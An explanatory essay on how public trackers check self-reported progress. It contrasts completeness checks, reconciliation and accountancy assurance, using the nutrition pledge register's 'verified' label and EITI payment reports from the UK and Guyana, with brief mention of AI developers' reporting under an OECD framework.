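# Self-reported progress and independent completeness checks in public trackers, with application to AI safety commitments

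## How a public progress tracker works and what can be checked

A progress tracker is a public record, updated over time, of what organisations have done about their commitments or duties. Governments and food companies report to trackers on nutrition pledges, mining companies report on their payments to governments and, more recently, AI developers have begun to report on how they manage the risks of their systems. The organisation that must carry out a commitment is the implementer. The implementer usually describes its own progress in a self-report. An intermediary, such as a secretariat or an accounting firm, collects these reports, checks them in some way and publishes them.

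Many intermediaries run only a completeness check, which tests whether the implementer has supplied everything the form asks for, without judging whether any of it is true. Accuracy verification tests the statements against evidence from outside the report and is much more expensive. Readers can easily mistake one for the other because an intermediary may call either a "review".

### One report, from promise to update

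Suppose a bakery company promises to cut the average salt content of its 50 best-selling loaves by 20% by the end of 2027, from 1.2 grams per 100 grams to 0.96. Most of the steps that follow come from the Global Nutrition Report's *How NAF commitments are cleaned, standardised and verified* (2025). The Nutrition Accountability Framework (NAF) is a public register of nutrition pledges.

The bakery first enters its promise in a form with standard fields, which require it to state what it will change, by how much and by when. Without these details, a company could promise only "healthier bread", and nobody could show that its progress report was wrong. Later the bakery fills in a second form, on its progress. In many trackers somebody senior then signs an attestation, a statement by the implementer that its report is true to the best of its knowledge. AI companies give one under the OECD's *Pilot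 for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The UK government's 2017 report on oil, gas and mining payments describes a lighter version, in which companies had a senior official approve the form. Signing puts somebody's reputation at stake, but it adds no evidence that the figures are right, because a director can sign in good faith without having seen the laboratory's second set of salt results.

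Software at the NAF then standardises the entries and produces data quality reports, which help staff find errors. If the cause of an error is clear, staff correct it; otherwise they email the company for clarification or missing data. They make corrections only with the company's approval and log every change. The commitment is already public during this process, with its status marked as pending. When the email exchange ends, staff change the status, for example to "verified", which in this register means that the data are available and clear.

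The timing of the next update depends on the tracker's cadence. On a calendar cadence, the bakery reports at fixed intervals, such as every March. On an event-triggered cadence, a report is due after an event such as a change of recipe. On a rolling cadence, the intermediary revises the record whenever new information arrives. Some trackers mix these. The OECD, for example, asks for a report at least every 12 months and may request more in between. Every cadence involves a reporting lag. If the bakery reports in March on the bread it sold in December, and the intermediary publishes the report in June, the newest figure on the site is six months old.

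### Why the implementer supplies the facts

Salt in bread is relatively easy to check because anyone can buy a loaf and send it to a laboratory. Most commitments concern things that outsiders cannot buy and test, such as how a ministry spent its budget, whether staff received training, or what a company decided after a failed test, and the implementer holds the records. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people in daily life judge honesty and competence from repeated dealings, but outsiders cannot easily see how public institutions work or understand their specialist knowledge, so societies have to create indirect ways of judging them.

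Reported figures can be checked on site, but this costs money. According to the WHO's *Data verification and system assessment*, a guide to checking the figures that clinics report, a desk reviewer can examine completeness and consistency, but determining accuracy requires a site assessment, through either a sample survey of facilities or regular checks by supervisors. Cost is also a concern for the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), under which countries publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay to governments. In a draft guide to such reports, EITI (2024) made cost effectiveness one of its criteria and allowed for cheaper methods, such as concentrating checks where the risk of error is highest.

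A tracker's lack of authority also limits what it can check. The Global Nutrition Report states that the NAF does not test self-reports against other sources because it has no regulatory role. A voluntary tracker has no right to enter a company's premises, and if it made inspection a condition of joining, fewer companies would probably join.

### The kinds of check, from weakest to strongest

The order below is rough because some of the categories overlap, and because a strong check on one figure can leave more of a report unchecked than a weak check on all of it.

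An intermediary that checks for completeness will notice if the bakery left the salt figure blank, but not if it wrote 1.02 grams when its laboratory had measured 1.12. The OECD's staff do this kind of check when they confirm that an AI company has answered every question and that its links open, without assessing the substance. O'Neill remarks that the untrustworthy have to mask their untrustworthiness, so an organisation that means to deceive will fill in every box. Blanks are more likely to come from organisations that are overworked or candid, which makes the check weakest against the reports that most need checking. It still has some value, because a company that has published "1.02" has made a claim that a former employee or a rival's laboratory can contradict.

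An internal consistency check compares the answers within a report with each other. If the bakery claims a 15% cut but gives averages of 1.2 before and 1.12 after, the claim doesn't match the averages, which show a cut of less than 7%. Countdown to 2030's *How to assess the quality of aggregated routine health facility data* describes a subtler check. The analyst divides the number of first antenatal visits in a district by the number of first doses of a five-in-one infant vaccine, and expects a ratio between 1.0 and 1.5. This would flag a district with 6,000 visits and 1,000 doses, but it would miss a district that inflated both numbers by 30%, because the ratio would stay the same.

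The checks described so far look only at the form itself. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accountant carries out specified steps on the underlying records and reports the facts found, without giving an opinion on what they add up to. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide, sets out the rules in its *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020). In the standard's worked example on purchasing, the accountant obtains a list of the year's contracts from management and picks out those above $25,000. For each of these, the accountant checks the bidding records for bids from at least three pre-approved contractors and compares the agreed price with the amount paid. These steps will catch a $40,000 contract with two bidders, but they will miss a string of $24,000 contracts and any contract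 that management left off the list. Some trackers use the word "verify" loosely by this standard, which warns accountants that writing "we verify" about such findings may mislead readers into thinking they have been given assurance.

Reconciliation requires a second party with its own record of the same transaction. If a mining company reports royalties of $12 million and the treasury reports receipts of $10 million, someone investigates the $2 million difference. Most EITI countries have used a method that combines this comparison with attestations that the figures match audited accounts. The comparison misses any payment that both sides leave out, because their records still match. Reconciliation also has a narrow range, because there is no counterparty for the bakery's salt content or for most promises about conduct.

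The two strongest checks are reasonable assurance and limited assurance. In both, an independent practitioner examines a report and states a conclusion about it. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines them by engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the report contains a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to influence readers' decisions. Reasonable assurance requires the practitioner to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows a higher risk, as long as the work still gives readers meaningfully more confidence in the report. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, so readers cannot infer a probability from the word "limited".

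The wording of the conclusion is the best clue to whether a company bought limited or reasonable assurance. In a limited assurance report, the practitioner writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement. The model texts in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) describe this level of assurance as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. A reasonable assurance report contains a positive opinion. At the bakery, a practitioner doing limited work might ask how staff calculated the average and discover that they had left out the six saltiest loaves, but would probably miss a few altered laboratory certificates. Reasonable assurance involves other forms of testing and, typically, larger samples, as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) explains in *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024). A practitioner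 who traced enough certificates back to the laboratory's own files would find the alterations. Even this might fail if the laboratory had colluded with the bakery and falsified its files too. ICAEW says that nobody ever tests everything and that assurance is never absolute.

### Accurate reports of broken promises

Suppose the bakery reports an average of 1.18 grams in 2028. It has missed its target by a wide margin, but its report is accurate, so a practitioner could still give it a clean opinion at the highest level of assurance.

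In the IAASB's terms, the salt in the bread is the underlying subject matter, the figure on the form is the subject matter information, and a misstatement is a difference between the reported figure and a proper measurement of the bread. Achievement depends instead on how the salt compares with the 0.96 grams that the company promised. Gill Spaul of the accounting network Crowe Global makes the same point to ICAEW about environmental reports: a reasonable assurance opinion means that a company has reported appropriately, not that it is green. A company may even report that it failed to collect the data it needed, and the practitioner can accept that. A bakery can also keep its promise but file a false report, for example by reaching 0.95 grams and typing 9.5.

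### Forty organisations, ten questions

A hypothetical tracker helps show what completeness figures measure. Forty organisations have made commitments, and each must answer 10 questions, so the tracker should hold 400 answers. Thirty organisations file reports, and they answer 285 of the 300 questions on their forms.

Item completeness, the share of questions answered in the reports that organisations did file, is 285/300, or 95%. Coverage of organisations is 30/40, or 75%. The share of all expected answers that exist is 285/400, or about 71%. Since every form has the same number of questions, the last figure is simply the product of the other two:

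0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125

An operator who announces "95% complete" is accurate but has left the ten silent organisations out of the denominator. This figure can rise even as coverage falls. Suppose the 15 blanks all come from three organisations that skipped five questions each. If those three file nothing next year and the rest report as before, item completeness rises to 270/270, or 100%, while coverage falls to 67.5%. Counting organisations can also mislead. Coverage may also mean the share of the relevant activity, and if the ten silent organisations sell 60% of the food in question, coverage of sales is 40%.

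Suppose someone now picks 20 of the 285 answers at random, compares them with outside evidence and finds that 4 are false. The best estimate is that a fifth of the 285 answers, or 57, are false. That would leave 228 true answers, 57% of the 400 the tracker should hold. This estimate is imprecise because the sample is small. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 44% false, or from about 16 to about 124 false answers. Still, the spot check is the only one of these exercises that tests whether answers are true. The 95%, 75% and 71% figures would be the same however many of the 20 answers were false.

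### Trust and trustworthiness

A reader who sees "95% complete" on the tracker's front page may well trust what the tracker reports. Whether that trust is warranted depends on how trustworthy the reports are, and here the four false answers matter more than the 95% figure.

O'Neill complains that public debate attends to trust and neglects trustworthiness, partly because polls can easily measure trust. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of British respondents said that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists, but these figures do not show whether a particular doctor or journalist deserves trust. Both trust and distrust can be misplaced. Professional investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the mistaken belief that it was more dangerous than measles. An intermediary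 can therefore do harm by making an untrustworthy tracker more convincing. O'Neill thinks forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

O'Neill says systems of accountability should provide a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. A system can do the first and fail at the second. The bakery might tidy its salt records because it expects an accountant to check them, while the public gets a conclusion in professional language that few can interpret. She advises anyone deciding whom to believe to judge particular claims and commitments and set aside general attitudes to types of institution. For the reader of a tracker, that means asking who compared the 1.02 grams with a laboratory result, and how many other figures they compared.

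## What "verified" means on the tracker of nutrition pledges

A pledge on the Nutrition Accountability Framework (NAF), the register whose forms the bakery filled in, can receive the label "verified" even though staff never compare reported figures with outside evidence.

The NAF grew out of the Nutrition for Growth summits, at which governments, charities, companies and others promise action against malnutrition. The first summit was in London in 2013, and later ones included Tokyo in 2021 and Paris in March 2025. The Global Nutrition Report, which is both a publication and the initiative behind it, began in 2014 as a way to track these promises. Many of the early promises were too vague to track. According to Devex's *Under half of Nutrition for Growth commitments were kept, report finds*, a news article from the month before the Tokyo summit, only 29% of past goals were SMART (specific,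 measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). The initiative launched the NAF in September 2021 to get clearer promises.

### Who registers and what they must enter

By 26 March 2026, 178 organisations had registered 587 pledges for the Paris summit, according to the Global Nutrition Report's *Statement Annex* (2026). Governments made 405 of them, civil society groups made most of the rest, and 11 businesses made 12. These totals leave out organisations that announced pledges around the summit but never registered them.

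The Global Nutrition Report's *A guide to the NAF Platform's Commitment Registration Form*, written for the 2021 form, uses an invented pledge as its example. In 2020, 20% of a country's children under five are stunted, meaning too short for their age, and the government promises to cut this to 10% by 2028. The government must enter the indicator and its unit, the baseline level and year, the target, and the start and end dates. It must also name its funders and give the estimated cost, or state that it doesn't know the cost or can't disclose it. An action plan and an interim milestone, such as 15% by 2024, are optional. The government also confirms that the pledge is SMART and that it will report progress every year and answer questions about its entries. Under the 2021 form a pledge could contain up to ten measurable goals, so the Tokyo figures below count goals. The current form has no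 separate goals.

Staff then score how SMART the pledge is. The Global Nutrition Report's *Assessing the SMARTness of nutrition commitments* lists 19 "ingredients". An answer gets 1 point if it is clear and fits the rest of the form, 0.5 if it is unclear or inconsistent, and 0 if it is missing or a placeholder such as "to be confirmed". One assessor does the scoring, a second checks it, and a third steps in if they disagree. The score for each of the five SMART dimensions is the average of its ingredient scores, and the overall score is the average of those five.

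Suppose the stunting pledge has three flaws. The baseline date falls after the pledge's start date (0.5), the government answers "no" to the question about total costs (0), and it lists its funders as one named agency "and other donors" (0.5). The baseline date is one of six ingredients under "measurable", and the other two flaws fall among the three under "achievable":

Measurable = (5 + 0.5)/6 ≈ 0.92

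Achievable = (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5

Overall = (1 + 0.92 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/5 ≈ 0.88

Apart from some credit for secured funding, the points are for clarity and coherence. If the government promised to reduce stunting but entered a target of 25%, above its own baseline, it would still get 0.5 for that field, and its overall score would fall by less than 0.02. Staff would at least ask about the error.

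### From submission to label

The check starts with the automated cleaning described earlier. The Global Nutrition Report lists the steps that follow. Staff delete test submissions and look for duplicates by hand. If two ministries seem to have registered the same stunting pledge, staff ask both before removing either entry. Staff then check eligibility, since the NAF accepts only pledges related to nutrition. A promise to extend cash transfers to more poor families might qualify, so staff keep it in the process and ask the ministry how it relates to nutrition.

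Next, staff classify the pledge as enabling, policy or impact. Enabling pledges improve conditions for nutrition work, for example by setting up a national committee. Policy pledges put a programme or strategy in place, such as treatment for malnourished children. Impact pledges promise a change in people's nutrition, as the stunting pledge does.

Staff email the pledge-maker in English with any questions from the scoring, and hold calls where necessary. In the stunting example, they would ask about the baseline date, the cost and the unnamed donors. They then use the answers to reassess the pledge's eligibility, class and score. The pledge-maker must approve every correction, which prevents the operator from rewriting the pledge but also lets the pledge-maker block corrections to its own entry.

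The outcome is a public status label:

| Label | When staff use it |
|---|---|
| Pending | The check is still under way |
| Verified | All relevant data are available and clear, either from the start or after clarification |
| Partially verified | The pledge-maker supplied some of the requested clarifications |
| Unverified | The pledge-maker supplied none of them or did not respond |
| Withdrawn | The pledge-maker no longer pursues the pledge |
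| Superseded | A more recent pledge by the same organisation replaces or modifies this one |

Withdrawn and superseded pledges stay on the tracker as an archive, so an organisation can't erase an embarrassing promise. Withdrawn pledges can still be left out of the statistics, as four goals were in the results of the first progress round. Four hardly matter among more than 900, but if many organisations withdrew the goals they were about to miss, the success rate would rise.

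"Verified", "partially verified" and "unverified" describe how an email exchange went. A company that answers every email promptly will be "verified" even if it invented its baseline, and an honest ministry will be "unverified" if it is too understaffed to reply. The operator says it does not check whether entries are true, whether promised actions are based on evidence, or whether they fit national priorities. For the Paris summit, pledge-makers themselves certified that their pledges fit national priorities. Staff check progress reports by a similar process, so the same limits apply to reported results.

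### Publishing before the check ends

Pledges are already public while "pending", and they can stay pending for a long time. On 30 September 2025, six months after the Paris summit, 46% of pledges were fully verified, 5% partially verified and 48% pending, according to Nutrition for Growth's *N4G Summit 2025 Statement Annex* (2025). By late March 2026, 60% were fully verified, but 33%, or roughly 190, were still pending.

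If the operator had published pledges only after checking them, the public would not have seen those 190 a year after the summit. Journalists could not have asked about them, and a government could have received credit in Paris without putting its target on record. However, many pending entries are poor. More than 90% of verified pledges score in the highest of four SMART levels, whereas about 55% of pending ones have no score yet or are in the two lowest levels. The headline total of 587 includes both verified and pending pledges, with no distinction between them.

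Before the Tokyo summit, the operator tried a mild form of holding pledges back. It offered a basic check to anyone who registered by 31 October 2021 and warned that later pledges might not feature at the summit, though they could still enter the annex to its outcome document.

Publishing early seems better for a check of this kind. Staff don't test whether entries are true, so a delay would protect readers only from unclear entries, which they can often spot themselves. The case for publishing early would be weaker if the check could catch false figures, because those look just like true ones.

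The "pending" label has no time limit. The shares for March 2026 add up to 100% without any "unverified" pledges, so either almost every pledge-maker had answered at least one question, or staff leave those who never reply under "pending". A date beside the label would let readers tell a pledge that arrived last week from one whose maker has ignored emails for a year.

### The 2024 progress round

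Organisations that made pledges for the Tokyo summit had agreed to report every year, but the first request for a report came in April 2024, more than two years after the summit. In the Global Nutrition Report's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the operator says the delay occurred because the initiative moved to a new host, the health organisation PATH, in 2023 and then had to raise funds.

The results appear in the Global Nutrition Report's *Progress Towards the Global Nutrition Targets*, published in 2025. The operator sent 202 organisations an invitation and five reminders, and extended the deadline from four weeks to twelve. It counted 174 organisations as "successfully reached", meaning they had opened at least one of the emails. Reports came from 111 of the 202, so coverage of organisations was 55%.

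These organisations had registered 922 goals and reported on 476. Staff could assess 352 of the reported goals, and judged that 103 had reached their targets and 119 were on course. The report's headline figure is that 63% of assessed goals (222 of 352) made positive progress. Those 222 are only 24% of all registered goals. Some of the 570 unassessed goals are probably going well too. Even if every submitted figure is accurate, the true share could be anywhere from 24%, if all 570 are failing, to 86%, if none are.

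Companies reported on 78% of their goals and governments on 37%, although governments had made more than half of all the goals. Organisations reported on 61% of enabling goals but only 32% of impact goals, which often require expensive surveys of the population. Staff could assess 43 of the 244 impact goals and found 18 of those on course or achieved. The published results are therefore least informative about whether people are better nourished.

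When the government opens the progress form for its stunting pledge, the form shows its baseline and target in fields that it cannot edit. The government then enters the latest stunting rate and the month and year it was measured. The 2026 version of the form has no question that requires a survey report or other supporting evidence, according to the Global Nutrition Report's *A guide to the Nutrition Accountability Framework Commitment Progress Tracking*.

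Staff compare the new figure with a straight line from baseline to target. If the pledge runs from the start of 2020 to the start of 2028, stunting should fall by 1.25 percentage points a year and stand at 15% at the start of 2024. For indicators expressed as percentages, the tolerance is 0.1, so a reported figure of 15.0% counts as on course and 15.3% as off course.

This is a very fine distinction to base on figures of unknown quality. In its advice for the 2024 round, the operator told organisations without new survey data that they could either say so or give their best estimate from similar information, such as a project survey in a province that is usually typical of the country. A government could thus estimate 15% from one province and be rated on course. Staff have more room for judgement on goals without numbers, which they class as "in progress" if the report clearly shows significant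 efforts. Before posting an assessment, the operator gives the pledge-maker a short time to confirm it or ask for changes.

The operator held no reporting round in 2025. It had told organisations to expect the next request after a year "at the earliest", and it issued a new form in March 2026 with added questions about cuts to humanitarian and development funding. Paris pledges follow the same cycle as the older ones. The promised annual rounds have so far happened every two years, and staff finished assessing the 2024 reports in February 2025, almost ten months after the first invitation. In autumn 2026 the latest publications on the Global Nutrition Report home page included no results from the new round, so the most recent overall results were still those from 2024.

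### Does the label mislead?

At least one publication has misread "verified". Global Health NOW's *Nutrition Improvements Require Stronger Commitments* (2023), a commentary on the framework, stated that organisations had "registered and verified" 926 goals. The operator later counted 565 fully verified goals out of 922. The commentary therefore overstated the number even in the tracker's weak sense of the word, and a reader new to the subject would probably have assumed the stronger sense. The accounting standard described earlier advises accountants against using the word "verify" for this reason.

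The operator itself claims a good deal for verification. Its report on the 2024 round says that the findings highlight the critical role of "thoroughly verified commitments in driving progress". The report gives figures for fully verified goals, and subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for all the others:

| | Fully verified goals | All other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 565 | 357 |
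| Reported on | 373 (66% of registered) | 103 (29%) |
| Assessable | 296 (79% of reported) | 56 (54%) |
| Reached or on course | 191 (65% of assessed) | 31 (55%) |

The last row offers little support for the claim, because a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance with only 56 goals in the smaller group. Among assessed goals, 64% of those with high SMART scores were on course or achieved, only slightly more than the 61% of the rest. The large difference in reporting rates is real but hard to interpret, because the organisations that answered emails about their pledges in 2022 are likely to be the ones that answered emails about progress in 2024, whatever the check did for the pledges.

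Defenders of the procedure can reply that nobody can audit a vague promise. If a ministry never stated its baseline, even an auditor with full access to its records could not tell whether it had kept its promise. The 2024 figures support this. Staff could not assess 124 of the 476 goals that organisations reported on, even though they accepted every reported figure, and the problem was much less common among verified goals. The emails also seem to make pledges clearer. When the Global Nutrition Report first scored the Tokyo goals, 24% of 897 had a high SMART score. By the 2024 round, after staff had sent out their questions, 571 of 922 (62%) did. A stricter procedure might also have discouraged reporting. Renata Micha, who worked on the framework, told Devex that the requirements had to be rigorous without becoming so onerous that organisations stopped reporting.

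This reply justifies the procedure, but it doesn't justify the name. The operator could call a pledge "clarified" and lose none of these benefits.

A later audit would also need more than clarity. The Global Nutrition Report's *Alignment of Nutrition for Growth commitments with food systems frameworks* analyzed government pledges from Paris and found that more than half had a SMART score in the top two levels. But none of the pledges that concerned only food systems identified funding already secured at submission, compared with 4.6% of those that concerned only health systems. According to the analysis, some governments may have had money they could not disclose, and better-designed pledges are not enough by themselves to improve nutrition.

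An auditor would need independent data as well. Anyone can download the tracker's full dataset, pick 20 progress reports and look for other evidence on the same indicators. For a national stunting rate, there may be a household survey to check it against. But pledge-makers plan to collect their own data for 78% of the Paris pledges, and in many of those cases the only figures may come from the organisation that made the pledge.

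## How oil, gas and mining payments are compared with government receipts

The company that pays a royalty and the government that receives it both record the payment, so a tracker can compare the two records, a check known as reconciliation. Most nutrition pledges don't leave two records to compare. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which began in London in 2003, relies on reconciliation. By early 2021, 55 countries were taking part.

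The design dates from when many governments published little about their income from oil and minerals. If an official diverts a royalty before it reaches the treasury, the payment appears in the company's report but not in the government's.

In each country, a multi-stakeholder group of government, company and civil-society members runs the process. The group decides what the report covers and endorses the appointment of an independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, which collects and compares the figures.

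### From threshold to published result

*Approach and methodology* (2019), the UK group's account of how it handled payments made in 2018, describes the usual steps. The group first sets a materiality threshold, below which payments are too small to compare. The UK threshold was £86,000 for each type of payment, in line with a law that already required large extractive companies to publish their payments to governments. Once a company's net payments of one type passed the threshold, all its payments of that type counted.

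The administrator then lists who must report. In the UK, it started with the 41 oil and gas companies and 21 mining and quarrying companies from the previous year, and government agencies identified ten more in oil and gas. Eight companies then came off the list because they had paid less than the threshold, one because another listed company had bought it, and one because coal was no longer covered. One mining company declined to take part, which left 61 companies.

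Each company fills in a template and, because British law protects taxpayers' confidentiality, signs a waiver that lets the tax authority share its data with the administrator. The group also decides what assurances must come with the forms. The UK required only the senior official's approval mentioned earlier. According to EITI's *Data quality and assurance* (2016), the Philippines also accepted a company official's signature, while Mali required one from each company's external auditor.

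The administrator then matches the two sets of figures. The UK group wanted an explanation for any difference above 1% or £10,000, whichever was lower. The administrator would therefore investigate a difference of more than £2,000 on a £200,000 payment, or more than £10,000 on a £5 million payment. The administrator contacts the company and the government, and corrects the figures if they can document the cause. Typical causes are a payment entered in the wrong year, a receipt filed under another taxpayer number, or a tax on some business other than mining.

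Finally, the administrator must name every company or agency that failed to report and assess whether the missing figures significantly affect the total.

Very little was missing in the UK. *Extractive industries payments to and refunds from UK government in 2018* (2019) gives the companies' net total as £1,226.11 million and the government's as £1,226.05 million, a difference of £60,000, or 0.005%. Agencies received another £24.16 million, about 2% of all their net receipts, from companies that were below the thresholds or did not take part.

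### Requirement 4.9 and the missing audit

Requirement 4.9 of the EITI Standard governs this procedure. Under its 2016 wording, each country had to assess whether the payments and revenues were subject to credible, independent audit under international standards. An independent administrator then had to reconcile the payments with the revenues and give an opinion on the reconciliation, including any discrepancies.

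Someone other than the administrator should already have done the audit that this rule mentions. A company's auditor examines its annual accounts, and a national audit office examines the government's. In most countries, the administrator relies on these audits and on managers' attestations. It may ask for vouchers to explain a difference, but it doesn't check the records behind figures that match. Its work is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, and *Approach and methodology* states that the administrator expresses no assurance on the transactions.

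A matched figure is therefore only as reliable as the audits behind it, and sometimes no audit has been done. In 2016, EITI noted that the auditors general of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mauritania and Senegal were several years behind and had not audited the reporting agencies. Even a good audit may provide little assurance about a single payment, because auditors look for errors large enough to matter in the accounts as a whole, and a $2 million royalty can be too small for that in a multinational's accounts.

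The accounts and the form may also record the same tax in different years. Many companies record a tax in the year it relates to, while EITI forms usually record it when the company pays. If a company pays its 2018 tax in March 2019, the tax belongs in the 2018 accounts but on the 2019 form. Whoever signs that the two agree has to reconcile such differences first.

### Guyana's report for 2018

Guyana's branch of the initiative, GYEITI, published a report covering the same year with very different results (GYEITI, 2021). The accounting firm BDO was the administrator. The figures here are from the original March version, which GYEITI revised in April 2021.

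Government revenue from mining, oil and gas, forestry and fisheries came to 27.63 billion Guyanese dollars (GYD), about 11% of the state's domestic revenue. The group limited the comparison to 59 companies and individuals: 47 miners and gold dealers, and 12 oil and gas companies. It chose miners that had paid more than GYD 60 million to three of the agencies, then added others, such as holders of large-scale licences and the five biggest gold dealers. Agencies reported GYD 17.83 billion from these 59 payers, or 65% of the total, and there is only the government's figure for nearly all the rest.

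The comparison came out as follows, in billions of GYD. Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Agency | Payers reported | Agency reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue Authority | 7.32 | 6.86 | +0.46 |
| Gold Board | 2.79 | 5.78 | −2.99 |
| Ministry of Finance | 0.00 | 4.28 | −4.28 |
| Geology and Mines Commission | 0.51 | 0.86 | −0.35 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
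| National Insurance Scheme | 0.24 | 0.00 | +0.24 |
| Total | 10.90 | 17.83 | −6.93 |

The gap of GYD 6.93 billion is 39% of the government's figure. Most of it comes from missing forms, so it doesn't mean that this much money went missing. Of the 59 payers, 41 filed nothing, and agencies had reported GYD 8.26 billion from them. Many of the miners on the list were individuals, and payers told the organisers that they feared for their security if personal data became public. No law required them to report.

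Tax confidentiality also left gaps in the government's figures. The Revenue Authority received money from more than 700 taxpayers in the sector but could not legally disclose their details, according to the Stabroek News column *Guyana’s 2018 EITI Report (Final Part)*. Signed waivers allowed it to file forms for 11 of the 59 payers. It filed none for the other 48, so GYD 1.51 billion of reported payments had no government figure to compare with. The National Insurance Scheme filed no forms, so the GYD 0.24 billion reported as paid to it had no government figure either.

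Because these gaps have opposite signs, they partly cancel out, and the net difference makes the comparison look better than it was. If one adds up the differences in the table regardless of sign, they come to GYD 8.32 billion. The amount that both sides reported can't have been much more than this:

10.90 − 1.51 − 0.24 = 9.15

So only about a third of the GYD 27.63 billion had a record on both sides.

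The attestations were also weak, mainly on the government's side. Managers had signed 15 of the 18 forms that payers filed, but the Revenue Authority and the Ministry of Finance sent unsigned forms covering 62% of the revenue in the comparison. BDO wrote that it could not conclude that the report covered all significant payments, or that the underlying data had been audited to international standards.

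Guyana's first report, which covered 2017, had also left GYD 3.8 billion unreconciled, or 27% of the government's figure, according to Stabroek News' *The 2017 Guyana EITI Report (Part II)* (2019). The first report led to 14 sets of recommendations, including a change to the confidentiality law. Guyana had not fully carried out any of them when BDO wrote the second report.

### What matching catches and what it misses

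When both sides file, matching is good at catching an omission by one of them. If an agency leaves out a receipt, by mistake or to hide a theft, the payer's form should still include it. This protection is lost when either side files nothing. In Guyana, an agency could have left out a payment from any of the 41 payers that did not file, and the comparison would not have exposed it.

Matching misses payments that both sides leave out and errors that both records share. Suppose a mining company digs up 10,000 ounces of gold, declares 8,000 and owes a 5% royalty. At $1,300 an ounce, it should pay $650,000, but it pays $520,000. The company and the government both report $520,000, so matching doesn't reveal the missing $130,000. EITI calls the method "agnostic" on whether companies have paid what the law requires.

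Mining royalties in Guyana depend on production figures. According to Stabroek News, the two agencies responsible for production data had no procedures of their own for collecting and monitoring what mining companies reported, and the Gold Board's production figures did not match the companies'.

Company and government records can also agree on a total that includes payments it shouldn't. Large oil companies in the UK may pay ordinary corporation tax and the special taxes on oil production in a single instalment. Ordinary corporation tax is outside the scope of the comparison for these companies, but a company that has not specified the split reports the whole payment. For 2018, the company and government totals for the special production taxes differed by only £10,000 out of £1.9 billion, but both could still include some tax unrelated to British oil.

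The payment reports that companies publish under separate legislation can be a useful third record. Publish What You Pay, a campaign for openness about resource revenues, compared them with the UK's EITI figures for 2016, but only 29 of the 58 companies had published one. The comparison could show that a company had given two different totals, but not that it had made the same mistake in both, because both totals came from the company.

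### The review of administrators' work

In 2018 the EITI board commissioned a review of what administrators were achieving. *Independent Review of EITI Reports and Reconciliation Reports* (Ravat, 2019) examined 30 country reports. The secretariat re-issued the text a year later as *Bridging the gap* (Ravat, 2020), so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

Anwar Ravat, an accountant, found that administrators spent much of their time on discrepancies between reported payments and receipts that turned out to come from clerical errors, timing or misclassification. They very rarely found anything more serious, even in Norway and the UK. Many reports ran to 300 pages or more, and administrators often compared 20 to 30 types of payment for 50 to 100 companies, including some very small amounts. He estimated that an administrator cost $100,000 to $125,000 per report on average, or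 $4–5 million a year for all countries, though he warned that costs vary widely.

He also found an "almost universal misperception" among stakeholders, including those he interviewed, that the administrator's work certifies the data as reliable. Another common mistake was to think that a reconciled payment must be the amount the company owed. He doesn't say how many people held either belief, but people close to the process misread it even though almost every report carries a disclaimer. The nutrition tracker's "verified" label invites a similar misunderstanding, but here the presence of an accounting firm seems to be enough to cause it.

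Ravat concludes, with caveats, that the procedures are "broadly adequate" to safeguard reliable data. His evidence doesn't support so favourable a verdict, because he reviewed finished reports, which contain only the differences that administrators found. If most of those are clerical, then matching mostly finds clerical errors, but the data could still contain many serious ones. The understated royalty in the example above, for instance, would never appear in his sample. About a quarter of the reports also didn't explain in enough detail how the administrator got from a country's audit rules to a judgement about its data.

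Serious differences might also be rare because of the check itself, since a finance ministry that expects a comparison has a reason to keep its books in order. A review of published reports can't show how large this effect is. Ravat found one clear benefit in countries with weak institutions, where the exercise seemed to fill gaps in the government's own data because no single agency had all the figures.

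### Why the figures are old

*From Reporting to Reform* (Westenberg and George-Wagner, 2015), written for the Natural Resource Governance Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, examined 22 EITI reports and found that their information was two years old on average. Oil and metal prices can change so much in two years that the reported revenues give a poor idea of current ones. The study also found that most reports covered only one of the three biggest news stories about the country's extractive industries in the year being reported.

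Much of the delay comes before the comparison starts. Citing a review by the EITI secretariat, Westenberg and George-Wagner write that groups generally waited 14 months after the end of the year covered before they began to hire someone to prepare the report. Preparing it then took about ten months. The rules allowed roughly two years, partly so that companies and agencies could finish their audits first, and groups used most of that time. Ravat later found the same pattern in the 25 reports from 2018 that he examined, none of which covered 2017.

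Guyana's report on 2018 followed this pattern. Training sessions on the forms took place in January 2021, more than two years after 2018 ended, and the report came out that March. The short time between training and publication may help explain why so few payers filed. The delay was no shorter for the report on 2020, which is dated June 2023 (GYEITI, 2023).

The UK has become much faster at publishing payment figures while still comparing them with government receipts. Its first report, on 2014, took 16 months, and the data for 2019 took 11. By then, UK EITI had begun to publish payment figures on its website without waiting for a full report (UK EITI, 2020). The 2021 figures were ready in July 2022, about six months after the year ended, with one material difference still unresolved (UK EITI, 2022). It helped that the UK had an established list of companies, waivers that remain valid from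 year to year, and very few differences to chase. For 2019, the participating companies accounted for 99.3% of potential payments, and the unreconciled difference was £10,000 (UK EITI, 2020).

### Validation, which judges the country

An administrator deals with one country's figures for one period. The EITI separately assesses whether the country is meeting the EITI Standard, through a process called Validation. BDO can do its job properly by stating that 41 payers filed nothing. The EITI then has to judge during Validation whether Guyana's reporting is comprehensive enough.

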